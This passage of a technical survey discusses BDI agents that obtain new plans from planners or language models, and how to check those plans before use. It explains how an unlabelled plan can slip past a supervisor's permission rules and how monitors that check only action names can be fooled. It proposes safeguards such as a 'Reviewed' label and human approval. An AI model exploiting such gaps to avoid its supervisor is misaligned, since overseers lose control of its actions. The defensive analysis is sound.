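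Having a second copy of the model review each proposed action did not help. The reviewer had the same history as the first copy and could not inspect the situation itself. The number of impossible actions barely changed, and the reviewer's objections used up so many steps that 15% of episodes on solvable tasks ran out of time.

The results on unsolvable tasks matter most for a BDI agent that asks for help when it has no applicable plan, because sometimes no plan exists. Across both settings, the models recognised only 32 of 360 unsolvable cases, or 8.9%. Usually they tried to carry out a plan anyway. They made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable task impossible, only once in 1,440 episodes. An agent with a fixed library would have reported failure, and a conventional planner that searched every possibility could have shown that there was no solution.

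Conventional search also found the shortest plan for every solvable task, including plans as long as 63 actions. A designer who has precise descriptions of the actions therefore has little reason to use a language model like these as the planner. Without such descriptions, a language model may be the only practical source of a new plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having a separate program block impossible actions before the agent takes them, but they did not test whether agents would recover after such a block.

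### Which limits still apply to a new plan

A plan that contains only the agent's existing actions cannot do anything those actions cannot do. If a helicopter has no action for landing, no planner can make it land. As with stored plans, this is a real limit only if none of the agent's actions can run arbitrary commands.

When an agent can obtain new plans, designers can no longer rule out a behaviour just by leaving it out of the plan library. A truck with a fixed library cannot deliberately enter a flooded area if none of its plans includes such a trip. If the truck also has a planner, it can build a plan for the trip itself. To keep the truck out, the designer has to make dry ground a precondition of driving or rely on a rule outside the plans.

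Monitors outside the agent, such as VIGIL or the guards in KAoS, can still check actions from a new plan, because their checks don't depend on which plan an action came from. But they need an accurate description of what the action does. After the repair described above, the patrolling robot's move(0, 1) takes it to waypoint 3. If waypoint 3 is closed and the monitor checks only the action's name, it will allow the move. The agent would have to send its new action descriptions to the monitor, or the monitor would have to track where the robot goes.

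An interpreter that checks plans against norms by simulating them can also check a new plan from a planner, because the planner already has a description of each action's effects. A plan from a language model might come without these descriptions, in which case the interpreter could not simulate it.

A supervisor's rules are easier to bypass when the agent can obtain new plans, because the rules depend on labels that a new plan may lack. If a planner produces an unlabelled plan that abandons a survey, a permission requirement for the feature Abandon does not cover it, and the truck can carry it out without permission. Conversely, an unlabelled plan that takes on a task at once would count as violating a preference rule that recommends plans with the feature Adopt.

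Myers and Morley's notation allows a simple safeguard. An activity specification can list features that a plan must lack, so designers could give every plan they have checked the feature Reviewed, and the supervisor could add one rule:

```
permission-constrained activity
  required features:   none
  excluded features:   Reviewed
```

The truck would then have to ask before it used any plan that nobody had reviewed. The agent must not be able to attach this label itself. Software could add some other labels automatically, such as Abandon for any plan that contains the action of abandoning a task, but it could not easily determine whether a new route planner deserves the label Optimal.

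A new plan can also change how the agent uses its old ones. If the interpreter chooses the first applicable plan, a new plan at the top of the file may displace one that worked well. If the new plan is at the end, the agent uses it only when no earlier plan is applicable, which is usually what the designer wants.

When an agent obtains a new plan, earlier proofs no longer cover the whole program. Suppose AJPF has proved that a truck never intends to cross a bridge it believes has collapsed. A single new plan that adopts the goal of crossing without checking this belief could make the result false. Earlier tests are also incomplete, because the new plan creates execution paths they did not cover, including those in which an old plan fails and the new one takes over.

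### Checking a plan before it enters the library

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends that a language model only draft plans, while the surrounding program decides whether to adopt them and monitors them according to explicit rules. In the paper's example, an agent looks after the power systems of a fleet of vehicles. When one overheats, the model proposes a diagnosis and a series of actions. Other components check the proposal against known hazards and permissions, and run a simulation. If the predicted risk is above a set limit, the system may reduce the vehicle's power, which is reversible, and alert a person. If any check fails, it takes no action and passes the case to a person.

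A BDI agent could check each new plan in a similar way:

1. A program confirms that the plan uses only known actions, with the right number and type of values.
2. A simulator starts from situations that satisfy the plan's context condition. It confirms that each action's preconditions hold in turn and that the plan reaches its goal.
3. The same simulation tests the plan against the norms and looks for unwanted side effects.
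4. Designers or software attach the labels that the supervisor's rules depend on.
5. A model checker and a set of test scenarios examine the whole library with the new plan in it.
6. A person approves the plan.

The second step requires a context condition, which a planner does not automatically provide. It finds a sequence that works from the agent's current beliefs, and the agent may later be in a different situation. A program can work out the condition by collecting every precondition that no earlier step makes true. For the plan that cleared the road, this gives:

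```
context condition:  at(P), depot(D), open(P, D), open(D, P)
body:               drive(P, D); load(D); drive(D, P); clear(P, Q)
```

The plan does not need have-tools in its context condition, because load(D) supplies the tools. If P, D and Q become variables, the agent can use the plan for other towns and depots. That makes the plan much more useful but also harder to review. Someone may have approved the original for one road, while the version with variables would also apply to a road whose debris is holding up a damaged building. The designer could add a condition that excludes such roads, or require approval for each new road.

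None of these checks can correct a false description of an action. If the description of clear(A, B) omits the risk of another landslide, the simulation will omit it too. The error could show up in the agent's log later, but only after the action had gone wrong, perhaps several times.

The fifth step can take too long for an emergency. AJPF took more than an hour to verify one version of the small satellite program. Cardoso and colleagues therefore assume that a robot has regular quiet periods, such as the night for a solar-powered rover, when it can repair and verify its plans before resuming work. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* suggests verifying in advance that a plan is safe no matter which short sequence of actions replaces one of its steps. This would avoid the delay, but the checker would have to consider a very large number of cases, many of them impossible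 in practice.

A truck in a disaster cannot always wait until night to use a new plan. Its designer could let it use the plan once, after the quick checks in the first three steps and with its supervisor's permission, but keep the plan out of the library until the remaining checks are complete. The supervisor would then approve one trip to clear one road, which is much easier to judge than every future use of the plan.
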